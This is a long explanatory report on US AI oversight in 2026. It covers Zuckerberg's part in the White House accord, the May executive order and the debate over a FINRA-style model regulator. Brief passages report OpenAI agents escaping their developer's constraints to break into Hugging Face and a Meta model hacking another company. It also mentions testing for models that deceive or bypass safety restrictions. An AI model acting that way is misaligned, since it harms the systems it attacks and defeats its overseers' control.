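# Mark Zuckerberg's part in the White House AI accord of September 2026

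## What happened, and who was involved

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge of about 300 words on how the companies will keep their most capable AI under control. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, had spoken with Trump by telephone in the week of 17 August. According to a White House official, Zuckerberg opposed a plan for an industry-funded body that would test new AI models before their wide release. On 24 September he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, and the two men talked about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then sent a draft pledge to other executives. The executives met Trump for lunch at the White House on 29 September and agreed on the accord, and Trump posted the text online that night.

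"Super intelligence" (SI) in the title means ordinary artificial intelligence, not AI that surpasses humans. Trump announced the same day that his administration would use the new term officially.

The signing is public record, but the accounts of the telephone call and of who wrote the draft come from anonymous sources. Politico first reported the call. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* retells that story along with a second person's rather different version. In the Semafor exclusive *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, Gold (2026) traced the accord to the state dinner. Politico confirmed that account later the same day, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Meta declined to comment to Politico on either story.

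### The people

Trump has wanted little or no new regulation. In mid-September he said the only AI regulation the United States needs is a "strong and smart president", according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times republished. He sees AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. The news agency AP reported that after the lunch he praised the companies' "self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding".

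In February 2024, Johnson, a Republican from Louisiana, set up a bipartisan House task force on AI, which published principles and a regulatory framework that December. In remarks released by his office (Turton, 2026, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*), he said that the leading laboratories had since moved so far ahead that much of this work was obsolete. He also said that he had urged the White House meeting "for weeks", and the Journal mentioned plans for the lunch before the state dinner took place. So the dinner did not lead to the lunch, though it may have led to the pledge.

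Zuckerberg's company, Meta, owns Facebook and Instagram and also builds AI models. His relations with Trump were once bad. Meta suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). The two now hold similar views on AI rules. In an August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that a policy delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. The Next Web calls this position coherent but points out that no public analysis weighs the harm of a month's delay against the benefit. Zuckerberg also thinks each laboratory should set its own pace, without coordination across the industry.

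Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips most AI companies depend on. He rejects calls for a pause. In mid-September Trump called Huang while he was on stage at a live podcast recording, and Huang put the president on speaker to tell the audience that robots would not take over.

Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, joined Zuckerberg and Huang in objecting to the industry-funded regulator. Yet a Vietnamese news article, 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, groups him with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose views on AI conflict with Zuckerberg's and Huang's. The reports may both be right, since Musk could worry about the speed of AI development and still distrust this particular regulator. The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* quotes him describing the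 accord as an agreement among the executives to grade "each other's homework", which he thought much better than each company grading its own.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been one of the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown. He signed, but told reporters afterwards that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed for the company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom the Journal describes as chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not sign, but he had popularised the plan that Zuckerberg opposed. In a July essay, Hassabis proposed a body to test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises US brokerage firms.

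David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's "AI and crypto czar" until March 2026. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, according to Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026). TechStory (2026) places Zuckerberg and Huang on a White House advisory council, apparently this one. Sacks thinks existing product-liability law and anti-fraud measures are largely enough for AI. He has mocked the FINRA-style body as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

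Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted more oversight than Sacks did. The main evidence for their views comes from the Journal's unnamed sources, who said Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system.

### Why AI oversight became urgent in 2026

The change began with Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company previewed in the spring and released gradually. Officials realised that attackers could use it against American computer systems. A senior official told the Journal that Mythos was a "red flashing light" inside the administration, and it prompted calls around the clock for days.

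In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) acted together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The concern about Mythos had been what hostile people might do with a powerful model, but these agents had escaped their own developer's constraints. White House staff widened their enquiries in response. The National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency took part in some of the evaluations, and senior health officials sometimes joined meetings about biological weapons.

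The companies continued to give reasons for concern up to the day before the lunch. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests. The next day, according to The Korea Times, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had warned prospective investors of possible existential risks to humanity.

AI needs data centres, which are large buildings full of computing equipment, and residents worried about their electricity bills and the strain on water and land. Polls showed that most Americans opposed such centres in their own communities. The opposition crossed party lines and became an issue in the campaign for the November midterm elections. Trump's supporters were also divided over his approach. Much of his movement favours AI regulation, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back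 off an AI executive order*.

Anger about electricity bills made closeness to the AI industry a liability for politicians. The accord's safety controls addressed fear of runaway models and did nothing directly about that anger, but Trump also used the lunch to respond to it, announcing that the companies would give more support to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. Democrats still won in November, and the new Congress is wary of AI, according to a later Wall Street Journal article, *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*, which the Hindustan Times also carried.

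### The split among Trump's advisers

The Journal dates the open quarrel to May, when Sacks persuaded Trump in a last-minute call to drop an executive order on the review of AI models. Trump said publicly that he dropped it because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, as Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported. The decision surprised Wiles and Bessent, and he later signed a slimmer version at their urging.

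From then on Wiles, Bessent and other officials met almost daily to discuss the risks and possible safeguards. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, often sided with them in pushing for more government scrutiny. They held regular calls with Altman and with executives at Anthropic. Meanwhile, Sacks, Zuckerberg and Huang urged Trump to keep regulation light, and in September the Journal wrote that they appeared to be winning.

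Some officials saw this as a contest between White House staff and outsiders who phoned the White House. They complained to AI companies that they could hardly build a consensus while the industry was divided and its chief executives went straight to the president. Some also privately looked into whether Sacks, whose firm holds stakes in many AI start-ups, could profit from blocking regulation.

When Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks argued against the May order, they found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff, according to Semafor, while OpenAI supported it. Vice President JD Vance worried about AI attacks on water and power utilities, but he said that companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked to him like a Trojan horse.

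There is little doubt that the split existed, since Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) also described one. Trump's reasons for his decision are much less clear. The Journal's account relies on unnamed people, and much of it conveys the frustration of officials who had lost the argument and had reason to blame a telephone call. Trump already believed that regulation would help China, so he may not have needed much persuading.

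### Law, self-regulatory organisation or voluntary commitment

The advisers were arguing over three ways to oversee AI companies, which differ in who writes the rules and who can punish a breach.

On the day of the signing, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner sought unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz objected because the bill gave the board and the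 department too much authority, and because federal standards also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Some Republicans also supported legislation. Cruz was working on his own bill, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, called for mandatory testing.

A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or funds and that makes rules for its members, sometimes under government supervision. Hassabis's FINRA-style body and the alternative Sacks preferred, modelled on the Motion Picture Association, both fit this definition. The two models differ widely, because FINRA reports to a federal agency, while the Motion Picture Association administers Hollywood's voluntary film ratings.

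The accord is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges the companies to keep. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii who co-sponsored Warner's bill, argued against relying on such promises because companies heading for the largest share offerings in history have every reason to put the share price first. Johnson's argument for them was mostly about speed, since Congress had struggled to agree and its earlier proposals had become outdated within months.

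The options are compatible. The signers acknowledged that it might make sense to turn their steps into law "over time". The administration had also prepared a framework for reviewing some frontier models before deployment. Schwartz reported in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* that it planned to review the framework with AI companies in early August. It then kept the document private, which annoyed smaller laboratories, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

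### Timeline, May to December 2026

- 21 May: Trump postpones the executive order on AI, and later signs a slimmer one.
- July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; Hassabis proposes a FINRA-style body.
- 4 August: The White House's planned date for reviewing its framework with AI companies.
- Week of 17 August: Trump and Zuckerberg discuss the FINRA-style body by telephone.
- 2 September: Axios reports that the administration is still debating such a body.
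- 14 September: Trump dismisses fears about AI as a hoax on his website, Truth Social.
- 24 September: Trump hosts the state dinner for Xi, with Musk, Altman and Pichai among those due to attend, according to Wang (2026), in *Trump and Xi Meet Ahead of State Dinner With Top A.I. Leaders*.
- 28 September: OpenAI cancels the release of Astra 6.1.
- 29 September: Cruz blocks Warner's bill; Trump and six company leaders sign the accord.
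- 30 September: Semafor and Politico report Zuckerberg's part in it.
- 15 October: Semafor reports that the White House's AI task force has adopted its charter, in Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).
- 3 November: Democrats win in the midterm elections.
- 3 December: The task force meets the six companies and sets dates for the first steps, in December and January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

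## The executive order called off in May 2026

Most of the executive order that Trump declined to sign on 21 May concerned the government's own computers. It would have given federal agencies 30 days to start strengthening their defences against AI-led attacks. The Treasury would have set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full text of the leaked draft.

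The dispute was over Section 3, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of powerful new models. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose these partners together, and the partners would use their early access to protect infrastructure. In several press accounts, the 90 days ended at the public release instead.

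Nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The draft also contained no procedure for a model that failed its review. Mitchell (2026) had reported in *SCOOP* the day before the planned signing that the order would leave that question for later.

The White House had spent weeks on the text, with extensive input from the industry. According to a Washington Post report reprinted under the title *Silicon override* (2026), the officials involved in the drafting included Cairncross, Kratsios and Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested models by agreement with the companies, and the department wanted to keep its leading role. Kahn noted that the intelligence agencies wanted that role too. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council,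 publicly suggested that the government might license models much as it approves drugs, and Wiles rebuked him on social media. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The drafters had dropped that requirement by 21 May.

### How the signing fell apart

Officials briefed Sacks earlier that week. The Post reported that he told them he could accept the order but wanted a shorter review window. On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the following afternoon. That night Sacks began raising objections, and on Thursday morning he called Trump. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due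 to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

Poor attendance may also have contributed to the delay. Four people familiar with the planning told Politico that it was part of the reason, since several chief executives could not come at such short notice. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to send less senior people.

### Who stopped it

Accounts of the cancellation differ mainly over how much credit to give Sacks alone. Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, among others, persuaded the White House to drop the order. If so, Zuckerberg was one of a small group able to stop a policy that the president's staff had finished. Semafor's account does not show how much he contributed, or whether Musk and Sacks would have succeeded without him.

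The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, said Wiles told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call. That explanation doesn't involve Zuckerberg. Politico's similar report, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), quoted a senior White House official who said that Sacks had called the president without telling anyone and "derailed it". But another Politico source said that Sacks was not the only obstacle and that some other industry leaders also opposed the order.

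The two versions can both be true, since Sacks could have made the decisive call while Zuckerberg and Musk pushed in the same direction. Whether Zuckerberg's call mattered depends largely on when it took place, and the reports conflict on the timing. Axios wrote that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Post opened its report by saying that calls from the three had helped persuade him, but further down, one of its sources put the conversations with Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone the signing. According to that source, Trump then told his staff that the order could not go forward.

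Meta said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the president had withdrawn the order, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order*, an AFP report in The Standard. Musk said that his conversation also came after the decision, and that he still did not know what was in the order. Both Meta and Musk had an obvious interest in denying that they had killed a safety measure. But Meta disputed only the timing of Zuckerberg's call, so there is little doubt that it took place. A call late on Thursday morning would fit both Axios's report and Meta's statement, but not the afternoon timing in the Post.

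The evidence for Sacks's part is stronger, though Wiles's remark reached the Journal second-hand, and she and Politico's official may not be independent witnesses. One of Axios's sources attributed the delay mainly to Trump himself, who "just hates regulation". Zuckerberg probably reinforced a decision that Sacks had already obtained, and perhaps helped to turn a postponement into a refusal, which lasted twelve days.

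### The arguments for and against

Sacks mainly warned that companies might come to need the government's approval in practice, even though the review was voluntary, and that a future administration could make it compulsory. He also thought reviews would slow American companies in the race with China and delay even small updates to existing models. Officials who had worked on the order replied that 90 days was a maximum, that minor updates would not have to wait, and that the order would not bind a future president anyway. The last reply is only partly convincing, because a later administration could tighten an existing review system more easily than it could build a new one.

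Sacks also doubted that the review was needed. He accepted that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate, but said on his podcast that approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. That was true of Mythos at the time, but it depended on each company continuing to withhold such models.

Other objections were more practical. Industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. One industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead the work on software flaws, and whether companies could still share a model with allied countries for testing while the US government had it. Frazier and Rozenshtein, two legal scholars who supported the order, conceded that a participating company would release its models later than one that stayed out. They also doubted that the Commerce Department's testing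 centre could handle the number of new models, since six had recently come out in three months. They added that officials could use the choice of trusted partners to favour some companies over others.

Supporters of the order wanted the government to find dangerous capabilities before hackers or foreign states could exploit them. OpenAI backed its general outline. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, had told reporters the week before that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government" in a way that put safe deployment first. Anthropic was also in favour, according to Kahn. Two of the companies most likely to face the review therefore supported the order, so it is hard to describe the opposition as the view of the whole industry.

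Some of Trump's allies thought the order was too weak. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed a letter urging him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

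Frazier and Rozenshtein made perhaps the best argument for the order, that without it officials would keep seeking access to models case by case, with no settled rules. There was already some evidence for this in May, when the White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. In June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls. It then worked with the company on security before they became available again, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Sacks was right that officials might go beyond voluntary cooperation, but they did so without the review system he feared.

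### The order Trump signed on 2 June

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the plan, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off an order forever because their models were becoming more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by telephone. Trump approved a 30-day window that night. Aides finished the wording the next morning, and Trump signed the order in private.

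The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs from the leaked draft in two places, apart from small wording changes.

| Provision | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's part in consultations | Through the director of its standards institute | Through the Commerce Secretary, acting through that director |
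| Who decides which models count as covered | Director of the NSA, with a classified benchmark | Same |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | Same |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorised | Same |
| Federal cyber defences and Treasury-led clearinghouse | 30-day deadlines | Same |
| Crimes committed with AI | Priority for prosecutors | Same |

The comparison casts doubt on some of the credit that Sacks received. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said that Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary, and that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the ban on licensing. But the framework in the leaked May draft was already voluntary, and the draft contained an identical sentence on licensing. Sacks may have won those two points before May, but they did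 not result from the cancellation, which did shorten the government's access by 60 days.

Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance and a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR, called this a minor win for the industry. He wrote in BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". Sacks praised the signed order and stressed that it ruled out a licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Neither WIRED nor Axios mentioned Zuckerberg in describing how the June order came about.

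### The review framework of August

The order left the details of the review to a framework that agencies had to complete within 60 days, by 1 August. A White House official said they met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, AI companies had still not seen the details when they arrived for a briefing on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also attended.

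Public knowledge of the contents comes from people who heard about them in those meetings. A covered model is closed-source, meaning that its developer does not release it for others to download and run. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The review excludes open models. As Nolan pointed out, that leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish theirs. Some American developers of open models feared that customers would prefer closed models that had the government's approval.

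Companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release, and officials encouraged them to send versions as close to the finished product as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Employees' access is also limited. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would constrain companies because they often use new models internally before release. Various officials, rather than a single agency, carry out the review.

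The White House never fully explained why it kept the text private. The June order classified the benchmark but not the framework, and it did not require publication. An official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the text private "baffling". Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to defend, since details of how a model can break into computers could help an attacker. It is much harder to see why the definitions and procedures had to be secret too.

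The secrecy also made the review harder to trust. A company that had not attended the briefing could not easily judge whether to take part. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that outsiders might attribute a model's approval, or a judgement that it was unsafe, to cronyism or political standing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, described the arrangement as a "de facto licensing regime". Sacks had warned of much the same outcome in May. On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

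## The plan for a FINRA-style body and the August phone call

In July, while federal agencies were still writing the voluntary review framework, Bessent was helping to develop a more permanent arrangement, an independent regulator similar to FINRA that would vet AI models for safety. Trump and Zuckerberg discussed this plan by phone in August.

### How FINRA works

FINRA writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes violations. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, closely retelling Politico's article on the call in *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*, reports that FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, which help fund it. Firms cannot choose to stay out. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that FINRA's rules bind its members with the force of law. Congress has used the same kind of organisation for futures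 trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, supervises FINRA. New rules need government approval, and the SEC can add to or delete the rules of any self-regulatory organisation it supervises. A firm that disagrees with a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with any member firm.

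The SEC's role was once much smaller. In the system's early years, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted the stock exchanges to lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". A Cato Institute commentary on FINRA and AI describes how that role grew. Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps, and the courts have recently pushed for more SEC oversight too. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a firm, which can end its business, before the SEC had reviewed the case.

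FINRA mostly supervises how firms behave, however, and has little to do with approving new investment products. The proposed AI body's main job would have been to test products.

### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis popularised the idea but did not originate it. Thomas had proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI in April, and Google adopted the FINRA structure in a policy paper in June. Hassabis, then still chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. He argued that AI was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that companies were too deep in a commercial and geopolitical race to give themselves time to catch up.

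He proposed a "Standards Body" under federal oversight. The industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need first-rate technical staff and large amounts of computing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The essay does not specify their share of the seats, though TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a board with an independent majority.

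The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". Other models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, vet important staff, protect their systems against intruders and spend enough on safety research.

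The labs would then share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safety restrictions. Government agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests. At first, the body would consult the labs when designing its tests. Later it would write its own and keep them from the labs, so that developers could not tune their models to pass.

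Once the process had proved "effective and robust", it could quickly become compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an interview from the day the plan was published, presented this power and screening as the plan's two main features. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

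Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, which agency would supervise the body, or how a developer could contest a result. The rules were meant to cover every frontier model regardless of origin, but TechCentral also pointed out that he did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs.

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe thought the plan was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, complained that Hassabis wanted to find out whether models were dangerous but had "no plan for what to do once they are". That seems a little unfair, since in the compulsory stage a model that failed could not enter the American market. But its developer could still use it internally, and Hassabis addressed this only through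 the possible slowdown.

Most of the industry's leaders reacted warmly to the essay. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, praised it, and Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall" and a good starting point for discussion. Amodei agreed that Washington should regulate frontier models, but in June he had argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. His comparison arguably fits better, because the aviation agency certifies aircraft before they fly.

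Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported on Bessent's plan. According to Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, the new regulator would report to the SEC. Wiles was reviewing the proposal, and Trump had not yet seen it. Silicon Valley leaders had complained about the government's improvised interventions in June, when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models and got OpenAI to make significant changes to its Sol model before release. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and a standing regulator could give them more certainty. Eastland and Cook reported that the type of testing, the funding and the SEC's exact role were still unclear. Bessent's plan resembled Hassabis's in outline, but the White House had not necessarily adopted every detail of the essay.

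### Where the comparison with FINRA holds

Supporters thought an industry body could keep up with the technology better than a government agency. Thomas said a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, which Congress does not let agencies pay. A body with its own income could pay that much and update its rules faster. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) made a conservative case for the plan, arguing that the model might be the right one because frontier AI moves at a different pace from federal rule-making. The same paper had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier.

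Thomas also expected AI companies to want the rules enforced, at least against each other. A rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company will usually gain from strict enforcement. This is plausible, but for the same reason, a company might fear a body in which its rivals have influence.

The comparison to FINRA gets weaker once the body starts judging models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy supported the general idea in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, but noted that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks become too easy, and a certificate gives little information about a system that its developer keeps changing. They recommended that the body certify a company's processes and monitor its models continuously, which would be closer to what FINRA does with brokers.

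They also noted that no FINRA inspection has ever produced information that was a national security asset. An AI tester would routinely produce such information, and its early access to every leading company's models would make it a prime target for spies. The SEC has no experience with security risks like these. Thomas wrote that it lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and he preferred to give supervision to a new agency built from the Commerce Department's testing centre.

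FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm's fees or votes count for much. The AI body would be much smaller. Thomas proposed that membership start with developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a threshold that only a handful of models had passed. Every member would compete directly with the others and supply a large share of the body's expertise. Thomas proposed charging the providers of computing power instead of developers, to reduce the influence of any one developer's money. Nguyen and colleagues went further and did not want any AI company to fund the work of defining "safe". They compared companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings of their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

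The Constitution generally bars Congress from giving coercive power to a private body unless a public official stays in charge of it. Morgan (2026) objected to the plan on constitutional grounds in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation. The Cato Institute commentary described a dilemma. If the government supervises the body loosely, a private organisation exercises public power, but if it supervises closely, the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid come back. The commentary proposed several small private testing bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field, with any decision to block a model left to the government.

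Thomas thought that the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act and give participants an advantage in federal contracts, but that compulsory membership and binding rules needed a law. So even if Trump had approved the plan in August, he could probably have created only the voluntary first stage on his own.

### Film ratings as an alternative

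Sacks preferred a scheme like the film ratings of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large Hollywood studios. The association introduced the ratings in 1968, partly to avoid government censorship. A board of parents watches each film that a distributor submits and rates it on a scale from G, for all ages, to NC-17, for adults only. No law requires a rating, but many cinemas will not show a film without one.

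Constantin's Next Web article on the August call, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026), described the AI version as a voluntary ratings scheme. If it worked like film ratings, customers would learn about a model's risks from its rating, but the rating would not stop the developer from releasing the model.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's body | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
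| What it judges | Conduct of brokerage firms | Frontier models before release | Suitability of films for children |
| Taking part | Compulsory | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Voluntary |
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly the AI industry | Distributors who submit films |
| Government supervisor | SEC | A federal agency, not named | None |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the industry | Exclusion from the US market, in the later stage | A restrictive rating |

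Constantin concluded that the White House was arguing only about how much self-regulation to have, since the industry would run both schemes. The choice was still important, because a body that could eventually keep a model off the American market would have far more power than one that publishes ratings.

Ratings suit films because the people who might come to harm, or their parents, decide what to watch. If hackers use an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital didn't choose that model and gains nothing from its rating. Film ratings also depend on cinemas to enforce them. Cloud providers and business customers might enforce AI ratings by refusing models with poor ones, but nobody can enforce them for a model that people can download and run themselves.

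Sacks's main worry about the FINRA-style body was that a voluntary system would become compulsory, a concern he had also raised about the May order. Webull's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* reports that he called the plan a "Trojan horse" on his podcast and warned that safety standards could disadvantage open models. His first concern matched the plan, since Hassabis had written openly that the tests should become compulsory once they worked.

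### Zuckerberg's August essay

Zuckerberg published his own essay, of about 6,500 words, on 10 August. Hassabis's proposal had been public for four weeks, but officials did not present the FINRA-style plan to Meta and other companies until the middle of the month. Zuckerberg's remarks on oversight were mainly about the 30-day review under Trump's June order.

According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he wrote that slowing American releases by as little as a month "could add significant risk to American leadership" and help foreign models pull ahead. Later reports quoted this sentence more often than any other, and some made the damage sound more certain than he had. An agency report in Mint, an Indian newspaper, changed "could" to "would". It also named China as the rival. Axios took him to mean China too, which is surely right.

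He had made the same point in July, when he said that 30 or 60 days might not sound like much but was "quite a meaningful amount of time" in such a fast-moving field, as Quartz (2026) reported. If the lead over China is only a few weeks, a month's delay could mean that a Chinese model is briefly the best one available. But this harm is easy to overstate, because a fixed 30-day review delays each release by a month without the delays adding up from one model to the next, provided that developers can keep training new models in the meantime. They can also do some of their own safety testing during the review. The argument is much stronger against a review with no time limit, or against a slowdown in development, which Hassabis's body might have coordinated.

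Zuckerberg was open to some government involvement. The Standard's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* quotes his preference for "a close proactive collaboration between frontier labs and the government" over a rigid timetable. As the Cato Institute (2026) explained, regulators would get access to models earlier in development, so they could act on problems without delaying release. Earlier access could well reveal some dangers sooner. But an unfinished model may behave differently from the final one, which is presumably why officials preferred near-final versions for the June order's review. The government would also still need a way to delay a release if it found a serious problem late.

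Much of the essay was about power. Zuckerberg told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk others were discussing. According to Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, he wrote that it was "inherently problematic" to think that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe, and that there is "no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". He wanted wide access to AI, including through open models that people could download and change. The timing was awkward because, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, one of Meta's own models had hacked another company only days before.

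### The telephone call

In mid-August, senior White House officials presented the FINRA-style plan to Trump and, separately, to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump and Zuckerberg spoke by phone soon afterwards, in the week of 17 August. Politico revealed the call on 3 September. English-language accounts of its report give only the week, but Antena 3 dates the call to 17 August itself.

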